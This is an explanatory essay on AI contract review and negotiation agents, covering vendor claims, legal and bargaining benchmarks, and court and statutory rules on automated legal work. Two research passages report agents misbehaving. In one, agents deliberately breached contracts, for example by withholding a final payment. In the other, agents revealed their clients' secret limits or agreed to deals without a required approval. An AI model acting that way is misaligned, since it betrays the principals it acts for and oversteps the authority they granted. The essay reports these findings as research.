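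In Microsoft's own tests, more than 90% of the edits were rated fluent, more than 95% concise and more than 85% relevant. Ambrogi notes that Microsoft released no results on an independent legal benchmark. Fluency and concision are a poor guide to whether a supplier should agree to a 140% cap. Microsoft's user documentation page, *Copilot for Legal*, describes all the product's outputs as "advisory only" and no substitute for qualified legal judgement.

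A product's name can suggest more independence than its description does. Workday's *Agentic Contract Review and Redlining Is Here* advertises a Contract Negotiation Agent to take over "the tedious mechanics of review and manual redlining" while people concentrate on strategy. On that description, it is closer to Uber's tool than to a negotiator. Ironclad's Contract Review Agent divides a contract into clauses and uses several specialised agents to assess and redline them, taking account of what the parties are negotiating and which side's standard form they are using. One customer, the energy company AES, values it for producing "a solid first draft in minutes", which a lawyer still has to turn into a reply.

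Users report widely varying savings. One of Microsoft's own lawyers told the company that a one-hour review can often be cut to several minutes, whereas Uber reports an average saving of more than 20%. The two are hard to compare because the lawyer was describing what often happens and Uber doesn't specify which types of contract its average covers.

### Luminance's two negotiating agents

On 7 November 2023, Luminance gave the NDA demonstration described earlier. Luminance (2023) announced it as the first time AI had completely automated a contract negotiation between opposing parties "without human intervention". The company called the product Autopilot and intended it for routine contracts such as NDAs.

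People influenced the result more than the phrase suggests. Luminance's chief lawyer, Harry Borovick, told the Law Gazette that, before starting Autopilot, each side would enter parameters in line with its own corporate rules. The software then negotiated over any terms that fell outside them. Later that month, the company's managing director, Jaeger Glucina, described the process as "under supervision" in an interview that Luminance published.

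The demonstration showed that software could carry a short negotiation from the first draft to a text that both sides' settings allowed. That was notable in 2023, but the conditions were favourable. Both sides used Luminance's software, the other company was a Luminance customer, and NDAs are short and fairly standard. The demonstration did not test the agent against a lawyer who was trying to slip in something like clause 19, or against a rival company's agent.

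Luminance told the BBC at the time that it planned a wider release in early 2024. More than two years later, the product's successor was still in beta. The company's announcements now put more emphasis on "contract intelligence", or drawing useful information from a company's contracts. In June 2026 it launched a new model for this purpose, Luna Crescent, according to LawFuel's *Luminance Announces New Vertical AI Model for Fast Contract Intelligence* (2026). LawFuel's *Cryptomathic Selects Luminance to Turn Contracts into Company-Wide Commercial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Luminance announced in September that Cryptomathic, a Danish IT security company, had chosen its software.

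### Pactum's negotiations for Walmart

The evidence of negotiating agents at work is better in purchasing than in legal departments. Pactum makes software that negotiates with suppliers on behalf of large buyers. Pactum's *Capture savings* explains that a buyer sets its request, such as a discount or more time to pay, and its limits once, and the agents then negotiate with every supplier in scope. The buyer's staff don't have to approve each message.

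Walmart first tried this with suppliers of things it uses itself, such as shopping trolleys and fleet services, and aimed to reach agreement with 20% of them. ProcureCon Supply Chain, a conference organiser, quotes the pilot's results from Harvard Business Review. Figures for the later expansion come from a Packative blog post for packaging companies. Some also appear in FOX Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors*, which attributes them to Pactum.

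| | Pilot | After expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | 100 invited (ProcureCon Supply Chain) or 89 (Packative) | More than 2,000 |
| Share that reached agreement | 64% | 68% |
| Average saving | 1.5% | About 3% |

The pilot produced either 64 or 57 agreements, depending on which supplier count is correct, but the difference has little effect on the result. The average negotiation took 11 days, so suppliers had time to think and consult colleagues. Packative also reports that Walmart gained an average of 35 more days to pay. FOX Business reports that about three-quarters of suppliers preferred the chatbot to a human negotiator.

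A saving of 1.5% is $1,500 on a $100,000 contract, which would hardly pay for a buyer to spend several days negotiating. Large companies never negotiate with most of their suppliers, because they don't have enough staff, according to a June interview in Procurement Magazine (2026). The savings therefore show that an agent can do better than no negotiation, but not that it would do better than an experienced buyer. Although the interview promotes Pactum, it also states that strategic suppliers and major contracts still need human judgement.

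Pactum's agents also have an easier legal task than the supplier's software in the earlier example. They mostly negotiate prices, discounts and payment dates, which are numbers that a program can compare with a limit. If a supplier agrees to wait 35 more days for payment, both sides can measure that concession. Clause 19 is harder because the software must first detect that a paragraph about data changes the meaning of the cap.

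Companies differ in whether a person approves the final deal. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, by the MIT Center for Transportation & Logistics, reports that Walmart uses AI to negotiate restocking terms for frequently purchased, low-margin goods "without human approval". At the shipping company Maersk, a human expert approves the final agreement. Maersk's AI obtained better prices after more rounds with the same supplier.

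Pactum has grown since the Walmart pilot and now lists more than 50 large companies as customers, with $55 billion of spending under management. One of them, the industrial company Honeywell, has run more than 2,500 autonomous negotiations and improved its payment terms by 10%. These figures come from Pactum, which has an interest in reporting good results, but they describe named customers and completed work.

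### Approval without a person

Some vendors also offer legal software that approves whole contracts without a person. The introduction to Dynamic Business' *The best AI contract review tools in 2026*, a November 2026 guide to 49 tools, states that AI platforms can "autonomously approve compliant agreements without any human involvement", but names no company that lets them do so. The guide draws on vendors' websites, analysts and reviews, so the statement is better evidence that vendors offer the feature than that legal departments use it. The guide recommends one product, LawGeex, specifically for approving large numbers of routine agreements.

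Approving a compliant agreement is simpler for software than negotiating one, because it doesn't have to write a counter-offer or persuade anybody. It only has to run its checks and accept the contract if they all pass. This could work well for a company that receives hundreds of nearly identical NDAs. But "compliant" means only that the software found no broken rule. If it had filed clause 19 under data protection, the supplier's contract would have passed with a cap of 140%, and nobody at the supplier might have read the promise until a lawyer had to deal with a data breach.

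## How good are machines at contract review and negotiation?

Software reviewing clause 19 has to notice that the promise to pay for data breaches falls outside the cap, and decide what to offer the customer instead. Any competent lawyer could say whether it got the first task right. The second depends on how badly the supplier wants the deal, what its insurance covers and how the customer is likely to react, so two good lawyers might disagree about it. Software now does much of the checking well. There is less evidence on how well it decides what to concede, and the results are less favourable.

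### Checking against a known standard

An early comparison, *Better Call GPT, Comparing Large Language Models Against Lawyers* (2024), used ten procurement contracts and a playbook, and treated senior lawyers' judgements as the correct answers. GPT-4 did as well as outsourced reviewers at deciding whether a contract had a given problem, and slightly better than junior lawyers. It took under five minutes per contract, while the junior lawyers took almost an hour.

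LawNext's *Legal AI Tools Show Promise in First-of-Its-Kind Benchmark Study* (2025) describes a broader comparison that the testing company Vals AI published in February 2025. It covered four legal AI products and seven tasks drawn from large American law firms, with lawyers as a control group. Harvey's product beat the lawyers at summarising documents and answering questions about them, but Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers* reports that the lawyers beat every product at redlining. Vals AI's follow-up that October, described in LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025), tested legal research, so it didn't show whether the products had caught up at redlining.

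Software did better at drafting. LawNext's *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025) describes a test in which the research group LegalBenchmarks.ai gave 30 drafting tasks to 13 AI tools and a group of lawyers. The lawyers produced a reliable first draft 56.7% of the time. The best lawyer managed 70% and the best tool, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 73.3%. If each attempted all 30 tasks, Gemini produced 22 reliable drafts, which is close to the best lawyer's 21 but well above the lawyers' average of 17.

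Some 2026 comparisons need more caution. BriefGlance's *Legal AI Showdown* (2026) reports that the contract review software Ivo scored 4.52 out of 10, almost level with an experienced lawyer at 4.56 and ahead of Anthropic's Claude for Word at 3.50. Three lawyers judged 19 reviews, but only one lawyer competed. That lawyer also got less than half marks, so either the judges were very severe or they wanted something other than what an experienced lawyer normally produces. LegalOn tested 11 models on their own and inside its own product. It reports in Artificial Lawyer's *What Legal AI Benchmarks Reveal That Model Names Don’t* (2026) that leading models on their own still failed at important review tasks. LegalOn sells the product, and admits that it expects buyers to view vendors' benchmarks with some scepticism.

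The latest scores come from a test that Harvey released in May 2026. An agent receives an instruction and a client's files and has to produce a piece of legal work, which passes only if it meets every criterion that experts have set (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026, *Introducing Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark*). In Harvey's *Legal Agent Benchmark Initial Results*, the best model passed 7.1% of the tasks. By 19 November the best model was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which passed 27.1% of 120 tasks, according to Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1*. Better models account for only part of the rise, because Harvey had removed some unsolvable criteria and Vals AI had improved the software around the models. The tasks also range well beyond contracts, from litigation to trusts.

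Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3% of the criteria. It could still fail most tasks because small gaps add up, as they would with Uber's suggestions. On a task with 35 independent criteria, for example, it would meet all of them only about 27% of the time. The 96.3% figure is more relevant to a lawyer who wants a draft to correct, but a company that plans to send the work out unread should care more about how often the model meets every criterion.

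Hallucinations probably cause only a minority of the remaining failures. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra passed only 16.3% of the tasks in Vals AI's run of Harvey's test. In a separate run, Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* reports about three material hallucinations per hundred tasks for the same model. Many of its other failures may be omissions or weak analysis. *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency* (2026) points out that a clause may contain no invented authority and still lack a necessary exception or remedy.

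Models also overlook mistakes that are already in a contract. *ContractScrub* tests the final check before signing, when a lawyer looks for leftovers such as a misused defined term or a reference to the wrong clause. Experienced lawyers created the test contracts. Thomson (2026) describes the sample as 3,014 items in 44 contracts and notes that each contract's own conventions determine what counts as an error, so the test has a clear answer key. Only one leading model found more than 60% of the errors, averaged across the categories. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 41 categories of clause and also measured how often a model wrongly reported that a contract contained no relevant clause. That mistake would be especially hard for a user to spot because the output contains nothing to check.

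A Japanese experiment shows where contract review starts to require knowledge of the client. *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026) describes a small model specialised in Japanese law, which its developers tested on official model contracts. It scored 0.829 out of 1 when writing a contract from a list of agreed terms, but 0.240 when reviewing a clause from the other side, listing the risks for its client and suggesting a revision. Claude Opus scored 0.475 on the review task. The marking scheme for the reviews came from the official commentary, which emphasises consequences for a start-up, such as how a clause might affect a later sale or stock market listing. Training the model to spot planted problems did not help it identify these consequences. The drafting score is based on only six contracts, but the gap between drafting and review is large.

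### Choosing what to accept

The closest test to the supplier's problem is RedlineBench, which appeared in June 2026. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Crosby Starts Contract Benchmark, Launches Agent Research Group* (2026), it was made by micro1, which builds tests for AI models, and Crosby, a law firm built around AI. Lawyers negotiated three invented deals, each over four turns, in which a start-up sold AI software to a much larger company. At each turn the lawyers wrote down the most important changes, which became the marking scheme for the models. A model received the current contract, its own side's playbook and a description of the deal, and returned a redline, which three other models marked.

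| Model | Overall | Opening turn | Fourth turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 50.5% | 30.3% | 58.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47.3% | 22.6% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 45.1% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.4% | 17.9% | 58.8% |

The models did worst on the opening turn, when they had to decide for themselves what to change in a clean draft. The lawyers agreed with each other most on that turn, for example about fees and limits on liability, so the low scores don't just reflect the tastes of particular lawyers.

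On later turns, the marking scheme listed which of the other side's changes to accept and which to resist. The models passed 80–99% of the acceptance items but only 6–50% of the resistance items. Software that accepted everything would score 100% and 0%. Under the instructions for one of the three deals, the start-up had to win the contract, which might excuse some generosity, but the pattern also appeared in the other two. A model that accepts changes too readily would get the 140% cap right, since the playbook allows it, and might well agree to clause 19 too.

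Every model also did worse when acting for the start-up than for its large customer. The start-up's lawyer has the harder task of protecting the company without scaring the customer away.

Crosby sells legal work done with AI, so it has an interest in the test's results. All four models tested now have newer versions. micro1 gives no score for a lawyer graded with other lawyers' marking schemes, and without one it is hard to say how bad 50.5% is. The difference between accepting and resisting is more convincing than the overall scores because it doesn't depend on how a human would have scored.

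### Bargaining games with a calculated answer

Economists can avoid arguing about what a good lawyer would do by inventing a negotiation in which every outcome has a known value. Liang and Xu (2026) did this in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, where a buyer and a seller bargain over a quantity of goods and a total payment. The buyer has private information about demand. They take turns making offers, and a deal is worth less the longer it takes.

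This game has a theoretical solution, called a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Each side follows the strategy that is best for it, given its beliefs and the other side's strategy, and revises those beliefs sensibly as offers arrive. For example, a seller might infer something about demand from the offers a buyer rejects. Liang and Xu calculated this solution and compared it with 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba.

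The agents reached a deal 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the greatest possible joint profit, before accounting for delay. But they took an average of 2.98 rounds, against 1.25 in the theoretical solution. If each extra round cut a deal's value by 10%, a deal reached in the third round would be worth only 81% of its first-round value. Under the paper's own assumptions, delay destroyed 21–34% of the possible profit. Liang and Xu treat these losses as a stress test. Software can exchange offers in seconds, so the real loss from two extra rounds might be trivial.

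The weakest models accepted a deal that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations. The middle group did so in 0.6%, and the strongest models never did. But the strongest models differed in how they divided the profit. When models from the same company negotiated with each other, the buyer's average share was 40% for OpenAI, 50% for Google and 70% for Alibaba. A supplier that chose its agent from a general ranking of models could therefore get one that created plenty of value but gave most of it to the customer.

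*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja and Zimmermann, 2026) sets a harder problem. In its main game, a caterer and a customer negotiate prices, deliveries and payments in ordinary language, then carry out the contract over 11 weeks. In some versions, ingredients spoil, deliveries go missing and prices change. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol played every combination of the two roles in six versions of the game, 162 negotiations in total.

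They reached agreement in 159, and their contracts were fairly efficient when nothing could go wrong, but they struggled when a lot could. In one such version, only three of the nine pairings produced contracts that were good for both sides on average. Across the experiment, 15.1% of the contracts left at least one side worse off than it would have been with no deal.

The agents did worse than a simple concession rule. A negotiator that follows the rule starts with an ambitious target and lowers it as the deadline approaches:

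> target = minimum + (opening target − minimum) × (1 − (time used / time allowed)^(1/β))

The minimum is what the negotiator would get without a deal, and β sets how fast it lowers its target. Suppose the opening target is a profit of £100 and the minimum is £20. Halfway to the deadline, the target is £80 if β is 0.5, £60 if β is 1 and about £43 if β is 2. The negotiator accepts any offer that meets its current target. Otherwise it proposes a contract worth slightly more than the target.

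The comparison slightly favours the rule, because Sajja and Zimmermann ran it with many different minimums and plotted the best results, whereas each pair of models appears as an average of three negotiations. Still, without seeing the other side's private information, the rule found contracts that benefited both sides in conditions where the models often failed to. It did require a numerical value for every offer, so the supplier could not use it on clause 19 without first working out what an unlimited promise was worth.

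The agents also left out contingency clauses, which specify what happens if something goes wrong. For example, a clause might let a caterer substitute a dish of equal value or make up a missed delivery the following week. Such clauses can improve a contract for both sides, and lawyers spend much of their time on them. The agents included them when Sajja and Zimmermann told them to, but the contracts hardly became more complete or easier to fulfil. Perhaps the agents could write the clauses but not work out which ones the deal needed.

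In a separate part of the experiment, agents often broke contracts on purpose. GPT-5.6 Sol, as the customer, typically withheld the last payment once it had received all the food. Breaches became much rarer when the prompt forbade them or mentioned future dealings with the same partner. The original instructions simply told the agents to maximise their gains, which partly explains the breaches. A company's lawyer would still want to know about them before giving an agent control of payments.

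### The model and the person behind it

In December 2025 Anthropic ran a small market in which AI agents traded real goods for 69 of its employees (*Project Deal*, 2026). Its model Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. Agents then did all the bargaining without consulting anyone, and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. One person's agent bought a snowboard identical to one the person already owned, which a longer interview might have prevented.

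Anthropic ran the market four times. In two runs it secretly gave some people a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. Opus got an average of $2.68 more than Haiku when selling the same item and paid $2.45 less when buying. These differences are large because the median price was $12. In one case Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65, whereas Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

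People hardly noticed the difference between the two models and rated the fairness of their deals almost identically. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed runs, 11 preferred their results from the weaker one. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) reports that model quality also affected prices in a later Anthropic pilot, Project Swap.

Other experiments varied the instructions instead. Liang and Xu describe a 2025 study by Imas and colleagues that used the same model throughout but had different people write its instructions. The results reflected and even amplified the differences between those people. Vaccaro and colleagues ran a competition in which 286 people wrote prompts for agents that carried out 182,812 negotiations. Prompting strategy again strongly influenced the results.

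In Project Deal, by contrast, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect. The findings may conflict less than they appear to. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more for the items they sold, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had given in the interview. The asking price seems to have mattered more than the instruction to be aggressive. Similarly, Liang and Xu found that the figure for patience in the prompt accounted for 90% of the variation they could explain in how agents divided the profit. A company may get more from working out its limits carefully than from telling an agent to be tough.

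The agent also must not reveal those limits to the other side. Liu tested 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on consumer negotiations such as refunds and hospital bills. Depending on the model, they revealed their client's limit in 2–80% of negotiations. In one case, an agent asked for $165 but told the other side that its client would settle for $145, and the other side paid $145. Of the agreements reached, 48% involved at least one breach of the agent's duties to its client, such as revealing a secret or agreeing without a required approval. The models were fairly small and ran with little or no step-by-step reasoning, so the strongest models might do much better. Liu also programmed the other side to exploit any limit it learned, which real opponents may not always do.

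### Advisers, coaches and delegates

In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) compared three ways AI can help a person negotiate. Their 243 participants played three bargaining games in groups of three, trading coloured chips that had a different value for each player. In one game, an AI adviser suggested moves. In another, an AI coach commented on players' own proposals before they sent them. In the third, players could let an AI delegate act for them. All three used the same model, which the researchers already knew outperformed people at this game.

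Of the participants, 44% liked the adviser best and only 19% liked the delegate best. But access to the delegate was the only kind of help that significantly increased a group's total gains. The model's suggestions were better than people's own proposals in every version of the game, but participants who had an adviser or a coach often changed or ignored its suggestions and went back to the kinds of trade that people usually make.

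The evidence that individuals gained by delegating is weaker, and Zhu and colleagues call it only suggestive. Much of the benefit went to other players. When one player used the delegate, players who were not using it gained 21.6% more. That is good for the group, but a lawyer has to get a good result for one client.

The experiment shows that human control can worsen results, since people may reject good advice, but it doesn't show that lawyers would do better by letting an agent negotiate. The researchers set the value of each chip in advance, so they could calculate how much a player lost by overriding the model. If the supplier's lawyer rejects a suggested clause, the lawyer may have information about the supplier that the model lacks. The model was also better than its users at trading chips, but the RedlineBench results give little reason to assume the same about contract concessions.

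### Why a negotiation has no answer key

A lawyer can check a cross-reference by turning to the clause it mentions, but there is no such test for a concession. Suppose the supplier estimates a 1% chance each year of a data breach that costs the customer £20m. Clause 19 would then cost the supplier £200,000 a year on average, which it might be able to afford out of a £1m fee. But an actual breach could bankrupt it, so a cautious supplier would refuse. Another supplier, offered the same contract with the same odds, might reasonably sign if it would run out of money in three months without this customer.

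The outcome doesn't settle the question either. The promise may have been reckless even if there is no breach, and the supplier will never learn whether holding out for another week would have got the customer to accept a cap.

RedlineBench judges models by comparing them with lawyers. This captures professional practice, but it can penalise a good move that none of the lawyers made. micro1 itself calls redlining "closer to poker than to math". Its lawyers also agreed less in the later turns, when they had to weigh one concession against another, so the marking schemes are least authoritative for the choices that depend most on the particular deal.

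Another way to measure performance in negotiation is to ask the people involved how satisfied they are. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026), pairs of people negotiated the sale of a web domain. In one group, an AI intermediary then interviewed each person in confidence and proposed a revised deal, which took effect only if both accepted. Both accepted in 65 of 75 pairs. People in this group rated their satisfaction with the final agreement at 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.90 in the group without the intermediary.

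The price stayed the same in 73 of the 75 proposals. The changes were to other terms, such as when the buyer would pay and who would handle the transfer, which few pairs had thought to include. A score based on price alone would have missed almost all of the improvement. But satisfaction is also a doubtful measure. Yang and Nyarko acknowledge that people may simply have enjoyed the extra attention or liked the idea of a deal in which both sides win. In Project Deal, people with a weaker agent got worse prices but were not noticeably less satisfied.

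Games with fixed values give the clearest scores because they leave out much of what a lawyer does. Liang and Xu's agents received the profit formulas in their instructions. The supplier's lawyer has no formula and has to find clause 19 in a long document, ask the sales director how much the customer matters and perhaps check the insurance policy. Sajja and Zimmermann did not allow the parties to renegotiate after signing, though businesses often do. In both studies, models negotiated only with other models, so neither shows how an agent would perform against an experienced human lawyer.

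Simulations can also make agents look worse than they would be in use. Liang and Xu removed the approval rules, cost checks and human sign-off that companies use with real systems, to see how the models bargained on their own. A simple program that calculated the profit before accepting could have blocked the money-losing deals. That safeguard would suit Pactum's price negotiations better than a contract with an uncapped promise.

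## How has the law told preparing a document from making a decision?

Judges and legislators distinguished filling in forms from giving legal advice long before software could negotiate. Each American state lets only licensed lawyers practise law, with some exceptions. Anyone may sell a blank form, but a seller who also tells the customer which form or clause to use may be practising law without a licence. When companies began to sell software that filled in forms, courts had to decide whether this counted as practising law.

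These rules mainly restrict people who do legal work for others. People without law licences do much of the drafting and negotiating of business contracts for their own companies, so a salesperson filling in the supplier's template is not unusual. The rules are a greater concern for the company that sells the software.

### Software that chose a debtor's exemptions

In January 2002 Jayson Reynoso, a Californian about to file for bankruptcy, paid $219 for 60 days' access to a website called the Ziinet Bankruptcy Engine. He typed in his debts, income and property, and the software produced a complete set of court forms. Judge Betty Fletcher (2007) wrote in *In re Reynoso*, a decision of the federal appeals court for the western states, that the software had worked out which official schedule each piece of information belonged in. It had also chosen his exemptions, the legal grounds on which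 a bankrupt person can keep some property, and cited a section of California law that Reynoso had never typed in.

The software added a statement in Reynoso's name that he had prepared everything himself and that "no one gave me legal advice". The statement left out the $219. An official noticed errors in the forms, questioned Reynoso and learned about the website.

Federal law let people who were not lawyers prepare bankruptcy papers for a fee, but according to a 1994 congressional report, they could offer only typing, not legal advice. In 2005 Congress wrote the ban on advice into the statute. Frankfort Digital Services, which ran the website, argued that it had not prepared anything because its customers used the software themselves. Fletcher disagreed because the software had reworded the customers' answers and determined where they went. It made no difference that the customers did the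 typing and printing.

The court then had to decide whether Frankfort had also practised law under California's rules. Fletcher relied on several facts together. Frankfort claimed on its website that its software "knows the law", and advertised a service comparable to that of a "top-notch bankruptcy lawyer". The software also chose schedules, exemptions and citations for each customer. The court held that Frankfort had practised law, and upheld fines and a permanent ban on preparing bankruptcy petitions in northern California. But Fletcher expressed no view on whether software alone could practise law, so it is unclear how the case would have ended if Frankfort had advertised more modestly.

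Ziinet chose the exemption and put it into a document for Reynoso to sign, whereas a system that made recommendations would have shown him the exemption and let him accept or reject it.

### LegalZoom's questionnaire

The software in the next case was much more like the supplier's template. LegalZoom sold wills, company documents and other legal papers online. In *Janson v. Legalzoom.com, Inc*, Judge Nanette Laughrey (2011) wrote that customers answered a branching questionnaire, and the software filled in a template written by lawyers. Employees checked the answers for spelling and consistency and tidied the layout, but LegalZoom threatened to dismiss anyone who gave legal advice.

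The software did sometimes nudge people. When customers making a will were deciding whether to protect their personal representative from liability, it showed them that most people had chosen to do so.

Todd Janson, who had bought a will from LegalZoom, and other customers in Missouri sued the company for practising law without a licence. They did not object to its blank forms. Missouri's courts had allowed the sale of do-it-yourself divorce kits, but Judge Laughrey thought LegalZoom was different. *Missouri Federal Court Says LegalZoom Could be Engaged in the Unauthorized Practice* (Balasubramani, 2011) quotes her reasoning. She reasoned that people who bought a kit understood that they had to get it right themselves, whereas LegalZoom's advertising promised that after a few questions "LegalZoom takes over". She also reasoned that a person had to program the software with Missouri law, and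 saw "little or no difference" between that and a lawyer who asks a client questions and then writes the document.

In *Janson et al v. LegalZoom.com, Inc* (2011), Judge Laughrey refused to throw out most of the case. Commentators disagree about how much her order decided. Adams Drafting's *LegalZoom and the Slippery Slope of Unauthorized-Practice-of-Law Analysis* treats it as a ruling that LegalZoom had practised law, while Balasubramani thinks it left a factual question for a jury. The parties settled before a jury could answer that question, and Laughrey gave the settlement preliminary approval in November 2011.

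Ken Adams, a contract-drafting specialist, found the reasoning unpersuasive in his Adams Drafting post. He noted that a printed kit also needs an author who knows the law, and that LegalZoom's employees did only clerical work. He saw no difference between giving a customer five printed forms and giving them one program that can produce the same five documents. The comparison is a good one, although Adams had a financial interest in the answer because he sold an automated confidentiality agreement himself.

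One reader replied that customers who use printed instructions do some of the legal analysis themselves, whereas LegalZoom's customers only answered questions. The facts partly support this reply, because customers did not see the finished document until LegalZoom delivered it. They could judge whether their answers were true, but not their legal consequences. The salesperson who answers the supplier's question about personal data is in a similar position.

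Some state legislatures have settled the matter by statute. In 1999 a federal court in Texas held that a program called Quicken Family Lawyer broke the state's rules. The legislature responded by permitting such software if it clearly states that it is not a substitute for a lawyer's advice, and an appeals court then set the ruling aside. North Carolina's 2016 statute is stricter. It requires that a lawyer licensed in the state has reviewed every part of each template, that customers can see the blank template or the finished document before they pay, and that the seller does not disclaim liability. These conditions address the risks of a template better than a warning does, but they would be hard to apply to a language model, which has no fixed set of clauses for a lawyer to review in advance.

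### Document review for $25 an hour

The best-known American case on machines and legal work was a dispute over overtime pay, not over practising without a licence. David Lola, a lawyer licensed in California, spent 15 months in North Carolina reviewing documents for the law firm Skadden. He earned $25 an hour and worked about 45 to 55 hours a week, with no higher rate for overtime. Federal law requires employers to pay time and a half above 40 hours, which would have added $62.50 to $187.50 to Lola's weekly pay. Because the requirement doesn't cover lawyers who are practising law, Lola had to argue that his work was not legal practice.

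He said he only looked for terms others had chosen, sorted documents into categories others had set, and sometimes drew black boxes over text according to a protocol. The trial court dismissed the claim because it thought any document review counted as practising law in North Carolina.

Judge Rosemary Pooler wrote the appeals court's 2015 decision reviving the lawsuit *Lola v. Skadden, Arps, Slate, Meagher & Flom*. North Carolina's statute did not mention document review, so Pooler turned to the state bar ethics committee's opinion on sending work abroad. The committee listed "document assembly" with accounting and clerical support, though it may have meant collating papers by this term. It classed reviewing documents and drafting contracts as legal support. Foreign assistants could do both kinds of work, but could not exercise "independent legal judgment in making decisions on behalf of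 a client".

Pooler inferred that practising law in North Carolina involves at least a little independent legal judgement. At that stage the court had to accept Lola's description of his job, and by that description he exercised none. The case could therefore continue, but the court did not find that the description was true or that document review is never legal practice.

Pooler then added that the parties had agreed at the hearing that a person reviewing documents is not practising law when doing tasks that a machine could do entirely. This agreement is better evidence of what Skadden's lawyer was willing to concede than of the court's rule, though people often cite it as the rule and Pooler did mention it in support of the result.

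### A German contract generator

German courts eventually allowed a product very like LegalZoom's. The publisher Wolters Kluwer sold Smartlaw, an online generator that assembled contracts from stored text based on users' answers to questions. The company advertised "legal documents in lawyer quality" for less than a lawyer would charge. The Hamburg bar association sued the company.

*The German Legal Services Act and the Smartlaw Case* (Meyer and Luz Barreiros, 2025) follows the dispute through three courts. Under the Act, only authorised people may provide legal services outside court. An activity is a legal service if it concerns someone else's concrete affairs and requires a legal assessment of the individual case.

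The first court, in Cologne, banned the generator. It reasoned, much as Laughrey had, that programming the software involved the same legal analysis a lawyer would do, only earlier. The appeal court disagreed, and in September 2021 so did the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court. The federal judges accepted that the publisher was creating the contract, and that this mainly served the customer's interests. But the publisher had written the program for typical situations, and a customer with unusual circumstances could not explain them. The software also followed fixed steps from each answer to a standard result, which the judges did not consider a legal assessment. The publisher still had to drop some of its advertising claims.

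The two sides described the same product differently. The official summary of the judgment, printed in Betriebs-Berater (2021), refers to "standardised" clauses selected according to the user's answers. The bar association's press statement, *Urteil des BGH zum Smartlaw-Vertragsgenerator* (Hanseatische Rechtsanwaltskammer Hamburg, 2021), refers to contracts tailored to individual needs. Both descriptions are fair, because a contract can suit one customer reasonably well even though every clause in it was written for customers in general.

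The German judgment fits the supplier's template better than Laughrey's reasoning does. The lawyer who set the 100% cap made a legal and commercial judgement, but not about Northfield Ltd or any other particular customer. The German judgment helps companies that sell language models less, because a user can tell a model about unusual facts and ask follow-up questions, and nobody has fixed the answer in advance. Meyer and Luz Barreiros leave open how German courts will treat tools like ChatGPT. The appeal court required an activity by a human, or at least something like human reasoning, so a court would also have to decide whether a model's output meets that requirement and whether the model's provider is responsible for that output.

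Meyer and Luz Barreiros also doubt that a ban would have protected anyone, since nobody had complained about the quality of the contracts. They suggest the law could regulate how a generator is built instead of who may profit from it. North Carolina's statute already partly regulates how generators are built.

### Chatbots that give legal advice

American courts now face the question with products that use no template. In March 2026 the insurer Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI in a federal court in Illinois, alleging that ChatGPT had practised law without a licence. The insurer had settled a disability claim, and it alleges that ChatGPT then helped the claimant try to reopen the case and draft many court filings. The case is unusual because the complaint comes from the user's opponent, whereas in *Reynoso* and *Janson* the issue was harm to the customers who had paid for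 the software.

A bill in New York's senate, S7263, would make a chatbot's owner liable for advice that a person would need a licence to give, even if the owner told users that they were talking to a machine. Texas adopted almost the opposite rule for software in 1999, under which a prominent warning was enough protection.

### When a score counts as the decision

Data protection law starts from the rights of the person affected. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. The person is still entitled to safeguards, which for contracts and consent include the right to have a human intervene and to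 contest the decision.

Companies could try to avoid Article 22 by splitting the work, so that one firm's software produces a recommendation and another firm formally decides. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with such a division in *SCHUFA* in December 2023. A lender had refused an applicant a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. The agency gave only an outline, citing trade secrecy, and argued that its clients made the actual decisions.

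The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise the applicant could have been unable to get an explanation from anyone, because the lender couldn't explain the score and the agency, which could, claimed not to have made a decision.

"Draws strongly" seems to cover more than a lender that adopts every score unread. It could include a lender whose staff open each file but almost always refuse applicants with low scores. The court did not say how often a lender must follow the score for the phrase to apply, so a lender can't rely on having its staff depart from one score in twenty to avoid it.

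In *Janson*, LegalZoom's proofreaders counted against it because Laughrey thought they helped turn a product into a service. Under Article 22, human involvement can help a company, because a decision falls outside the rule if a person really considers the case. Adding a human reviewer to legal software could therefore reduce a company's problems under European data protection law but increase them in Missouri.

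Article 22 protects individuals, so a company can't rely on it if an agent negotiates its contract badly. A sole trader might be able to if software refused them a contract because of a credit score. Britain has replaced its own version with looser rules in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. These rules treat a decision as solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in it.

### Preparatory tasks under the EU AI Act

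The EU's AI Act comes closest to putting the difference between preparing and deciding into a statute. It imposes extra duties on high-risk systems, including those for certain uses listed in its Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring, education and the administration of justice. Article 6(3) exempts a system on that list if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The system must also do one of the following:

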